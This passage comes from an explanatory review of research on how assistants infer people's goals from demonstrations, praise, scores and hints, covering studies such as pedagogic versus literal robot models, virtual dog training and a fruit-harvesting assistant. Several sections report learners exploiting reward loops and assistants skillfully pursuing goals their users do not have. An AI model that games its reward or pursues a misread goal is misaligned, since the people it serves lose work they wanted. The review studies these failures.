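The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and H0 is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. The formula for H1 is less strict than the grass example and has the teacher cross the grass three times out of four, because a real person would not always find the most informative route. The recursion could continue with a human who teaches R1, and so on.

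### Which mistake costs more

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff, which includes every assistance game,

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes three steps, and each uses one assumption:

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0), because R1 is the robot's best response to H1. No other robot does better with that human.
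2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0), because the human does at least as well with R0 after switching from H0 to H1. The human may be irrational in any other way, as long as the attempt to teach doesn't backfire.
3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1), because R0 is the robot's best response to H0.

The two mismatched pairs rank second and last, so taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher.

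We can check the ranking on the grass example by having the robot state a probability that the grass is allowed. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it is not.

| Human | Robot | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1/18, about 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 1/6, about 0.17 |
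| Literal | Pedagogic | 1/4, or 0.25 |

If the two robots only had to answer yes or no, they would do equally well, because both would answer "no" after seeing the person on the pavement. But one puts the probability of "yes" at 1/3 and the other puts it at zero, so if asking a question took little effort, only the first would have reason to ask.

The theorem tells a designer who doesn't know what kind of people will use the robot only that the literal robot has the better worst case. Which robot does better on average depends on the game and on how many people teach. With the penalties above, the pedagogic robot gains 1/18 with each teacher and loses 1/12 with each literal person, so it does better on average only if more than 60% of people teach. In another game the break-even point could be much lower.

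The theorem also covers only these two kinds of human. The polite user who writes "fine" when disappointed is neither acting directly on the goal nor trying to teach it, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a literal robot working with that user.

### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each person moved through small grids of colored tiles toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colors could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. A robot had to infer from the person's path which of the eight applied.

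In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own path. In the teaching condition, they learned that another person would see their path and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive this learner's points as a bonus. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles, which would make little sense if they only wanted to reach the goal.

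The literal robot assumed a Boltzmann-style person. The pedagogic robot assumed a person who also values every increase in the literal robot's belief in the truth, with settings chosen in earlier research to match real demonstrations. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with teachers. But with teachers, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the pedagogic robot's expected advantage with teachers did not appear.

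The advantage did appear when the researchers replaced the human teachers with simulated ones that followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem must come from how real teachers differ from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching condition were acting literally. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition.

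They then simulated a population in which only 70% of teachers follow the pedagogic model. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated people who mix the two styles from one step to the next. When everyone used the same half-and-half mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy was 97%. When each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant, it was again 90%, so differences between people lowered its accuracy more than the average departure from the model did.

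This explains only part of the result. The pedagogic robot was still ahead of the literal one in simulation after losing ten points, so the real teachers must have also departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan's case for the literal robot rests mainly on its tolerance of these unknown departures, and the evidence for that tolerance is one data set from a task with eight possible goals.

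### Predicting people and inferring their goals

The step-by-step mixture predicted the teachers' paths far better than either pure model, but giving the pedagogic robot this more accurate model of people did not make it infer the teachers' goals more accurately.

Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a nine-item example, restated here in terms of the cover letter. Suppose there are nine replies, three from satisfied users and six from dissatisfied ones. Two models give the same probabilities for a satisfied user's reply, 2/3 for "great" and 1/3 for "fine", but different probabilities for a dissatisfied user's reply.

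| Reply | From satisfied users | From dissatisfied users | Model A, if dissatisfied | Model B, if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Fine" | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| "Not quite" | 0 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine replies four times as probable as model B does. But an assistant has to infer the reverse, the probability that a user is dissatisfied given the reply. Under both models, "great" and "not quite" determine whether the user is dissatisfied, so the inferences differ only for "fine". If a user is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied before replying, the probability of dissatisfaction after "fine" is 1/2 under model A and 2/3 under model B. Two of the three people who wrote "fine" were dissatisfied, so model B gives better inferences. It gives the nine users' true states a combined probability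 of 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 1/8 for model A.

However, the calculation starts from even odds, although two thirds of the recorded replies came from dissatisfied users. Model B's mistake about "fine" happens to make up for that wrong starting point. With the right starting odds, model A would infer better too.

The general claim still holds, because every practical model of people is wrong somewhere. A model could predict the length of people's replies almost perfectly, and so score well overall, while misjudging the one word that shows whether they are satisfied. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their models of human builders by cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. A low cross-entropy is encouraging, but an assistant trained with the best predictor will not necessarily be the best at working out what real people want.

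### Options the person never considered

Pragmatic inference depends on knowing what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warned that a designer may get them wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) examine the consequences in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shopper would have bought the cheap pack after noticing it, the robot has inferred the opposite of the shopper's actual preferences.

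Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by simulating people who demonstrated routes across grids with patches of lava. Each simulated person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true set. The median loss was zero for every type of error they tried, so a wrong set usually left the robot's behavior no worse.

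The averages show a different pattern because a few losses were very large. The worst type of error had an average loss of 2.06, while the next worst had an average of 0.23. In the worst type, the two sets overlapped only partly, and the best route was one that only the robot thought was available. The person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, which pushed the robot toward the opposite goal. As with the peanuts, the person chose something for lack of a better option, and the robot took that choice as a sign of what they liked.

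### Rewards as messages

People also teach with praise, scolding and treats. One can interpret these as reinforcement for a learner to collect, or as communication about whether an action was right. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that human teaching depends on communication. They describe a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, whereas someone who wrote that way only for praise would have no reason to continue.

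The two interpretations lead to different behavior when a task has several steps. Suppose a dog's owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that takes the biscuit to mean "right move" learns the route, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible gets more by walking back and forth along the path and never going inside. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. An owner who expected the dog to maximize biscuits would prevent this loop by rewarding only the final step or by punishing backward steps heavily enough.

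Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), tested which kind of learner people have in mind. They told participants to train virtual dogs to enter a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Each participant watched 24 dogs make one move each and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback containing a positive reward cycle, even when the researchers used each person's own judgments of which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would welcome. In a repeat with 80 people and two different scales, 71 did.

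People do not seem to correct this when they see it fail. In a related experiment described in *Social is special*, some of the virtual dogs went back along the path for more rewards, and participants kept rewarding them. People who receive feedback also look for a message in it. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. A system that simply maximizes human approval therefore starts with the wrong interpretation of most teachers' feedback.

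Even when people use feedback to communicate, they can mean different things by it. Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by the pattern of their responses and found two large groups. The first, of 15 people, rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. The second, of 16, rewarded any step onto the path and punished any step into the garden, whichever direction the dog was heading. A dog that walked backward along the path would therefore tend to receive punishment from the first group and praise from the second.

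Most people in the second group had understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned reaching the house when they described it in their own words. They wanted the same result as the first group but signaled it differently. A learner that interprets praise as "right move" would learn the route from the first group but could learn from the second that walking away from the house is correct.

### Silence and scores

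Even a trainer's silence can mean either that an action was correct or that it was incorrect. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual agents by reward and punishment. They sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the incorrect ones.

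| Strategy | Correct action | Incorrect action | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually a reward | Usually silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually a reward | Usually a punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually a punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 |

Their model of a trainer has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent about an action that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent about one that seems incorrect with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

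- after a correct action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after an incorrect action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

For a reward-focused trainer with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5%, the probability of silence is 14% after a correct action and 86% after an incorrect one. Silence therefore favors "incorrect" by about six to one. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values swapped, it favors "correct" by the same margin. For a balanced trainer, with μ⁺ = μ⁻, silence carries no information.

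An assistant that had learned from reward-focused partners would treat a punishment-focused user's silence as disapproval. It might keep rewriting letters that the user was happy with, and the user could stop it only by starting to give praise. Punishment-focused sessions made up less than 3% of the total, which suggests that this mismatch would be rare. But the participants knew they were training an agent, and someone trying to finish a letter may have less reason to give praise.

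Loftin and colleagues also built algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy, including one that infers it during training. These algorithms learned from less feedback than methods that treat feedback as a number to maximize. Differences in strategy therefore do less harm when a system allows for them, but the researchers had to decide in advance what kinds of difference to allow for.

People disagree about what numerical scores mean, as they do about praise and silence, even though scores look more precise. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set. In this card game, the player looks for three cards that either all match or all differ on each of four features (number, shape, color and fill). Each board of twelve cards had only one solution. The robot's moves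 followed a script, so every participant scored the same attempts.

Everyone gave successes nearly perfect marks, averaging 9.87, but people gave partial credit for failures in different ways. A failed attempt can be close to success because it includes cards from the solution or because it satisfies the rules on several features, and it can do one without the other. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's scores. Nine people's scores depended detectably only on the number of solution cards, seven people's only on the number of features, and 20 people's on both. Each person gave just 34 scores, so some of the 16 who seemed to use one factor may have given the other a little weight, though their explanations in interviews fitted the pattern.

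The goal and the robot's behavior were the same for everyone, so this is unusually clean evidence for the third of the four links, that people signal differently. One person could give a score of 6 to mean "two of these cards are right," and another could give it to mean "you are following most of the rules." People who rate a language model's outputs may differ in similar ways.

Georgiou and colleagues then trained models in simulation on scores generated from each person's strategy. Some reasonable strategies produced significantly better players than others. People's familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference to how well their strategies worked, so recruiting experts would not obviously solve the problem.

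### What the teacher believes

A person's signals also depend on what they believe about the situation. Shaheen, West and Zhang showed this in a randomized trial with 211 people (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026). Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a grid and fetch a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable and that the edges of the holes were completely safe. The others read that the ground was extremely slippery and that Elfie could slide in. Participants never saw Elfie attempt a route, so they could not check what they had read.

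Everyone then gave feedback in three ways, by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made Elfie stop and plan again. People who had read about slippery ground favored routes that kept away from the edges, with no detectable difference among the three kinds of feedback. The overall shift was about one standard deviation. Changes in how dangerous people rated the edges accounted for roughly half of this shift when the pictures showed dry grass, and a third when they showed ice. Some of the rest may reflect people doing what they thought the text called for, though the researchers had worded the text as a description of the ground to discourage that.

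A robot that assumes people know the ground as well as it does would misinterpret this feedback. If the ground is stable, someone who steers Elfie away from the edges will seem to the robot to like long walks, and it may learn to take detours for their own sake. Asking for corrections instead of comparisons would not help, because the person's false belief affects both. The trial used a simple grid and a sharp contrast between safe and dangerous, so everyday misunderstandings may have smaller effects.

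Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) report in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's beliefs about the agent also affect their feedback. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis included only 46 people per group, after attention checks excluded many others, and only answers they were extremely confident in. This evidence is therefore weaker than that from the Elfie trial.

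If beliefs do have this effect, a preference for the cautious drive may mean that the person values caution, or that they want to arrive quickly and doubt that this car can do so safely. Dandekar and colleagues measured the effect of wrong beliefs in a grid with a cliff, using simulated raters and an agent that made a set share of its moves at random. When the agent made no random moves and the raters knew this, training on their preferences produced an average return of 7.92. When the raters wrongly assumed that 30% of this agent's moves would be random, the return fell to 1.71.

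Overestimating the agent also did harm. When half of its moves were random, raters who assumed it had perfect control led it to walk too close to the cliff, and it did worse than with raters who knew its limits. Raters with accurate beliefs produced the best return at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, the agent did better with raters who thought it made no random moves.

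## Experiments in which an assistant learns from a partner's behavior

The systems in the previous section interpreted people by rules that designers had written. An assistant can also learn its own interpretation by practicing with a partner who knows the goal. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained assistants this way and then paired them with people. Each assistant had learned to interpret one partner, and with a new one it sometimes competently pursued the wrong goal. The grids and networks were small, but few later experiments come as close to showing the whole mechanism.

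### Training an assistant and its partner together

Two neural networks move around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. In each game only one kind is worth collecting, and only one network, the principal, is told which. The other network is the assistant. Each object of the right kind adds 1 point to both networks' scores, whichever network picks it up, and each object of the wrong kind subtracts 1 point from both. A game lasts ten moves.

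The networks cannot send messages, so the assistant has to infer the right kind from how the principal moves. In the inner loop, which is a single game, the assistant's weights stay fixed and it adapts only through its memory, which starts empty. In the outer loop, training adjusts both networks' weights after each batch of games to raise the shared score. The principal stands in for the eventual human user, but it learns too, so the pair can settle on any code that works.

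Some of these codes depend on what the principal doesn't do. In one version, each move by the principal subtracted 0.4 points, and the assistant learned to infer the right kind when the principal stayed still. A companion paper, *Training an Interactive Helper* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019), describes a simpler case. Objects appear one at a time at the ends of a row of five cells. If the first object is good, the informed partner collects it. If not, the partner stays put, and the helper concludes that the other kind is good. With the helper, the partner made about 4 moves per game instead of about 29, and the score rose from 6.0 to 9.3. Staying still is informative only because this partner reliably moves for good objects. A person who sat still while reading the instructions would look the same to the helper.

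In another version, each network could see only the neighboring cells, and the assistant already knew the right kind of object in half of the games. When it didn't know, it asked by moving into the principal's view. The principal then stepped toward the object if it was the right kind and stayed still otherwise. The meaning of the assistant's move also depended on timing, since the principal did not respond when an assistant that already knew the answer wandered into view late in the game. A new user would have no way of knowing these rules.

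The codes also varied between training runs. In a version where the assistant had to follow the principal to see what it collected, both networks tended to make their first move in the same direction, but that direction differed from run to run. Woodward and colleagues note that this makes partners from different runs less compatible and the assistants less likely to work with people. This variation suggests that what an assistant learns depends on its training partner, which is the second of the four links.

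### Ten people take the principal's place

In the test with people, the objects were lemons and plums, and the networks received the grid as an image. Ten people who were unfamiliar with the research each played with one of ten trained assistants. They played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, after ten practice games of each type. Participants were told that the assistant did not know which fruit to harvest and had to learn this from them, so some may have tried to teach it.

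| Players | Average score | Part from the human or principal | Part from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Human and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Human and assistant, without wrong-fruit games | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Human alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | none |

Much of what the assistant had learned from an artificial partner also worked with humans, since people scored significantly higher with it than alone. But in about 24 of these 200 games (12%), the assistant inferred the wrong fruit and collected only that. Without those games, the average score was 4.7, statistically equivalent to the score with the training partner.

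Since 88% of the games averaged 4.7 points and all of them together averaged 4.2, the other 12%, the wrong-fruit games, must have averaged about 0.5, which is far worse than playing alone. By the same arithmetic, the humans earned about 3.6 points in those games and the assistants lost about 3.1, although the second figure could be off by about a point either way because of rounding.

These assistants found and picked up around three fruits of the wrong kind in ten moves. They could still see, navigate and harvest, but they used those abilities for a goal the person did not have. An assistant that had lost its skill would have wandered about, bumped into its partner or collected both kinds of fruit, and its contribution would have been close to zero. The result is strong evidence for the fourth link because the researchers had assigned the goal and knew what it was.

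The paper does not give the wrong-fruit rate for games with the training partner. This weakens the comparison between 4.7 and 4.6, since the researchers removed failures only from the human games. If the rate had also been 12% with the training partner, the errors would have nothing to do with the change of partner. That seems unlikely, because training pairs that failed as often and as badly as pairs with a human would have needed to average about 5.2 in their other games to reach 4.6 overall. In a similar version of the task, a pair scored only 4.9 even though the assistant could see from the start which kind of fruit was right.

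Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to "co-adaptation," meaning that the assistant had become too accustomed to its principal's way of communicating. This is plausible, but a person might also have stepped on a plum by accident on the way to a lemon, which would have misled any observer. Showing recordings of the same human games to assistants from different training runs could separate the two explanations. All the assistants should make errors in the same games if the cause was human slips, but in different games if it was co-adaptation.

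The assistants had no chance to notice their mistake, because they never saw the score during a game.

### Following a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept following its partner even though it could see that it was losing points. The agent moves through a hilly simulated landscape with obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains 1 point for each correct visit and loses 1 point for each incorrect one, and it receives these rewards as part of its observations. Training often included a scripted partner that knew the order, so the agent could follow it instead of losing points by guessing.

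For the test, the researchers replaced this expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still crossed the terrain skillfully, but it followed the anti-expert and collected so many penalties that it scored much lower than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the result was a capability failure. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent.

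*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the original paper on this agent, reports that the agent also kept repeating a wrong route after the partner had left. In another test, the partner demonstrated a cycle in one of two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

This behavior has two possible explanations. The agent may have misread its partner, treating the partner's route as much stronger evidence of the correct order than the penalties. Or it may have acquired a habit of following the partner and replaying the path later, without inferring which order is correct. Both would have earned the same reward in training, where the partner was nearly perfect and following it never led to a run of penalties.

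Several details of the training make the habit explanation plausible. The agent had an extra training objective, predicting its partner's position, because without it the agent ignored the partner and learned nothing. The landscapes also became harder whenever the agent copied well. In an easier setting without this increase in difficulty, agents first learned to follow the partner, then to remember the route, and finally to try different orders themselves and use the rewards to find the right one. By the end they did better than the partner. The agent in the misleading test may never have reached that last stage, because the rising difficulty kept copying worthwhile.

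Bhoopchand and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remembers a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the partner leaves. If the agent then visited the new positions in the old order, it would have learned something about the task from its partner, whereas if it walked the old path, it would only have copied movements.

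Either way, this is weaker evidence about assistants than the fruit experiment. The scripted partner never reacted to the agent, so its route was only a demonstration. The agent was also earning points for itself and wasn't supposed to serve any goal of the partner's. But the case does show that information which contradicts a learned way of using a partner may have no effect, even when it is in plain view. An assistant might similarly keep relying on "that's fine" while the user rewrites every letter by hand.

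Both papers recommend training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones, so that the agent learns when to follow. Neither tests this on the agent itself.

### A partner modeled on real people

Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant in their Minecraft building game with a model based partly on recordings of people playing, whereas the principal in the fruit experiment had never seen a human play. The Minecraft game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant cannot compare every possible goal with what the human has done and has to generalize from the houses it saw in training.

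Their method, AssistanceZero, separates interpreting the human from deciding what to do:

1. A neural network looks at everything both players have done and estimates which type of block belongs at each location.
2. The same network predicts what the human will do next.
3. A search procedure uses both predictions to simulate possible continuations and picks the action that seems most useful.

The true house is known during training, so the network can learn from its errors in step 1. In this way it learns an interpretation of the human's actions, and that interpretation stays fixed when the network is used with a real person.

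A standard reinforcement learning method, which had to learn interpretation and action together, built at most 7% of the house. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. This was a fairly harmless capability failure. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

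In the experiment most relevant to the second link, the researchers trained a separate assistant with each of their eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with near-optimal builders did worst overall, and those trained with the hybrids of imitation and planning did best. The algorithm and the houses were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the training partner.

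The worst assistants did not necessarily misread their partners. The tests measured how much of the house got built and how many actions the human needed, and an assistant can score badly on both by being too passive. The partners also differed in speed as well as in how they signaled. Working alone for five minutes, the near-optimal models completed at least 96% of a house, while real people completed 42%. An assistant accustomed to a near-optimal partner may have had little practice at helping with a half-built house. The networks already predict the house the partner wants, so a test for wrong interpretation would compare that prediction with the house the partner actually wanted.

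Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert human helper, and with that expert. Each participant built the same house in all four conditions, and the order of the conditions varied. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero could learn from their corrections.

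This is good evidence that an interpretation learned from a simulated partner can work with real people when the simulation resembles them. But the participants used only the assistant trained with the best human model, not one trained with a near-optimal builder, so we don't know how much the choice of model matters to a real user. The gap between 3.1 and 4.0 could come from misread intentions, clumsy building or both.

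### Allowing for wrong answers

A system can also ask its user direct questions and allow for some wrong answers. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, did this with simulated robots that can walk or run in different ways. The robot first trains on many tasks with known rewards. It then faces a new task, such as running backward, without being told what the task is. For each of ten questions, a person watches two recorded movements and picks the one that fits the task better.

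The method, called ANOLE, starts with a pool of candidate tasks. For each candidate, a neural network predicts which movement someone with that task in mind would prefer. ANOLE assumes that up to two of the ten answers may be wrong, because if it discarded every candidate that conflicts with an answer, a single mistake could eliminate the right one. It weights each candidate by the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out without more than two of the ten conflicting with that candidate.

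Suppose the robot has received four answers and will receive six more. A candidate that agrees with all four could still be right if the next six contain zero, one or two errors. These cases can occur in 1, 6 and 15 ways respectively, so the candidate's weight is 22. A candidate that conflicts with one answer has a weight of 1 + 6 = 7, one that conflicts with two has a weight of 1, and one that conflicts with three has a weight of zero. ANOLE chooses each question so that either answer will remove as much of the total weight as possible, and at the end it picks the candidate with the fewest conflicts.

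When all the answers were correct, the simple algorithm did as well as ANOLE. When the researchers flipped each answer with a probability of 20%, both did worse, but ANOLE's performance fell much less. ANOLE also worked on three tasks with human answers, which had an error rate of only 6.2%, and the results were better than with the simulated errors. We would expect this because, if errors are independent, more than two of ten answers will be wrong about 32% of the time at a 20% error rate, but only about 2% of the time at 6.2%.

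ANOLE's tolerance for faulty answers came from the way it weighs answers. Ren and colleagues also tested a network that learned to infer the task directly from people's choices, and they added random errors to its training data to make it more robust. It still did worse than a version of ANOLE that asked its questions at random. The researchers suspect that such a network has trouble inferring the task from so few yes-or-no answers.

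The human answers fitted the system's assumptions unusually well. An arrow on the screen showed the direction the robot was supposed to move in, and people were instructed to choose the movement that matched it. Their preferences therefore meant what the system assumed they meant, and the remaining errors were mostly slips. ANOLE would have no protection against a user who signals differently, such as one who thinks they should flag the movement that needs correcting. If the task is to run forward, all ten of that user's answers will favor running backward. The candidate task "run backward" will then conflict with none of the answers, so ANOLE will select it with as much confidence as the method allows, and the robot will run the wrong way.

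### Unfamiliar partners since 2025

In 2019, Woodward and colleagues proposed training an assistant with a population of partners to stop it from adapting too closely to one. Researchers have since made this a standard approach to "zero-shot coordination," or working with a new partner without practicing together first. They usually test it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soups. Networks that train only with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions, such as always walking clockwise around the counter, and then get in the way of partners who don't follow them.

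Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, observe that methods for diversifying partners often fail to produce agents that work reliably with new ones. They instead create virtual versions of the game in which certain situations are blocked, so that the agent meets many kinds of imperfect partner. This improved coordination with both people and other agents.

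Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether training in varied surroundings could replace training with varied partners. In their game, two agents score only when both stand on the same one of two marked locations. An agent that had trained with itself on many layouts did well on new layouts. But when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as an agent trained on varied layouts with varied partners. This supports the earlier worry that varied tasks can't replace varied signaling styles.

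For Overcooked, the researchers trained six partners in many randomly generated kitchens and saved a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training, so the copies varied in skill. They then trained a new agent with this group. The agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. In a study with 73 people, this agent earned higher scores than five alternatives, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The agent had never seen the two kitchens used in the study, while most of the alternatives had trained in them.

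The agent adjusted to its partner's ability. In one situation it could put an onion into either of two pots. With a skilled partner it used the nearer pot, and with a less trained one it used the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would be cooked. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate the partner's skill from the agent's memory, and the estimates became more accurate as the game went on. They caution that the memory captures general skill better than a particular partner's intentions, and that the variety of training partners still limits performance.

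Variety is also hard to measure. The researchers compared how differently the partners in each method's training group acted in the same situations. The group from an older method, CoMeDi, was the most varied by this measure, at 0.43 compared with 0.30 for the researchers' own group, yet the agent trained with it scored lower with people than theirs did. Partners may need to vary in the ways that people do. The methods also differed in several other ways, so the result does not show that variety is unimportant.

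The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns a set of strategy types in training, then estimates its partner's type during the game and changes its behavior accordingly. It did well with people in a demanding version of Overcooked, but its developers describe it as adapting to new partners whose strategies resemble those it knows. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, try to avoid private conventions by encouraging agents to coordinate by attending to the same prominent objects, a signal that a stranger is likely to share.

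Agents have clearly become better at working with strangers since the fruit experiment. But both cooks in Overcooked know they are supposed to deliver soup. An agent that misunderstands its partner will block the way or duplicate work, but it usually won't pursue a goal the partner doesn't have. Results from this game are therefore evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar behavior, and much weaker evidence about how they handle hidden goals.

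Some new studies do hide the goal from the assistant. In one task from *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches someone who wants to put together two blocks of particular colors and has to guess which ones. A late guess makes the help less useful, while a wrong early guess can badly hinder the task, because the helper works toward the wrong pair until it revises the guess. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tries to learn the goal sooner by choosing actions that lead the person to reveal more with their next move. This works only if the robot knows how people with each goal would respond. Its developers wrote those responses by hand and hope to replace them with ones learned from demonstrations or generated by language models. The robot's interpretation would then depend on how closely the learned or generated responses match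 those of the person it is interacting with.

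## Language models trained with simulated teachers and users

Language models already share a language with their users, so they have less need to invent private codes like those in the fruit experiment. But learning to use feedback takes many conversations, and holding them with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have other language models play the teacher or the user. If those models give feedback differently from people, the assistant may learn an interpretation that works better on the models' feedback than on people's.

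### A teacher that knows the answer

Cook et al. and Klissarov et al. both turn problems with checkable answers into lessons. Cook et al. used 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and their main student was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. The teacher can be a copy of the same model because it is given the solution and so doesn't need to be better at mathematics. Each lesson is one inner loop, in which the student revises its answer after each of the teacher's comments and earns a reward of 1 if it is right within four turns and 0 if not.

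The student has eight separate lessons on each problem, and training compares their rewards. The advantage of a lesson with reward r is

A = (r − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

If two of the eight lessons succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, ignoring a discount that Cook and colleagues apply across turns. Training then makes what the student wrote in the successful lessons more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely. Any interpretation of the teacher's comments that leads to more successes therefore becomes more common.

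Klissarov and colleagues use much the same procedure. They instruct the teacher not to reveal the answer, and when they checked lessons given to Gemini models and GPT-5, they found signs that the teacher had revealed it in only about 0.3% of cases. So the students have to work out how to use a hint.

### How far the skill transfers

The skill carried over to situations outside the training lessons. Cook and colleagues trained students in lessons of up to four turns, and these students continued to benefit from comments when lessons lasted ten turns. Training on mathematics also helped them use comments about failed tests in programming.

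The test most relevant to an assistant replaced the teacher with a "lazy user" who reveals a problem one piece at a time. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B solved the mathematics problems.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Problem in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 94.4% | 63.7% |
| Reinforcement learning in lessons | 94.1% | 69.9% |

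Both kinds of training helped about equally with whole problems, but only the lessons helped much with problems given in pieces. The students who had lessons apparently learned something about using what the other party tells them. They still did 24 points worse on problems given in pieces than on whole ones, compared with 29 points worse before training. A missing piece of a mathematics problem is also easier to interpret than "that's fine," because its meaning hardly depends on who supplies it.

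Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, on mathematics and then gave it a teacher in three new domains. Its average score rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single attempts left the average unchanged. Two thirds of the gain came from linguistics puzzles, where the score rose from 42% to 56%. Scores on abstract reasoning puzzles and competitive programming rose by only three to four points each.

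They also tried ten tasks without a teacher, and the average score rose by just under five points. The largest gains were in sorting words into hidden groups and navigating mazes. Two of the tasks were closer to an assistant's work because they involved finding out what someone wants. The score for eliciting preferences rose from 29.3 to 32.5, and the score for recommending films hardly changed.

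This is good evidence for the first of the four links, that training changes what a model does with feedback. In one example from Klissarov and colleagues, the original model repeated its wrong answer to a differential equation twice despite detailed corrections. The trained model revised its answer after each comment and got it right on the third attempt.

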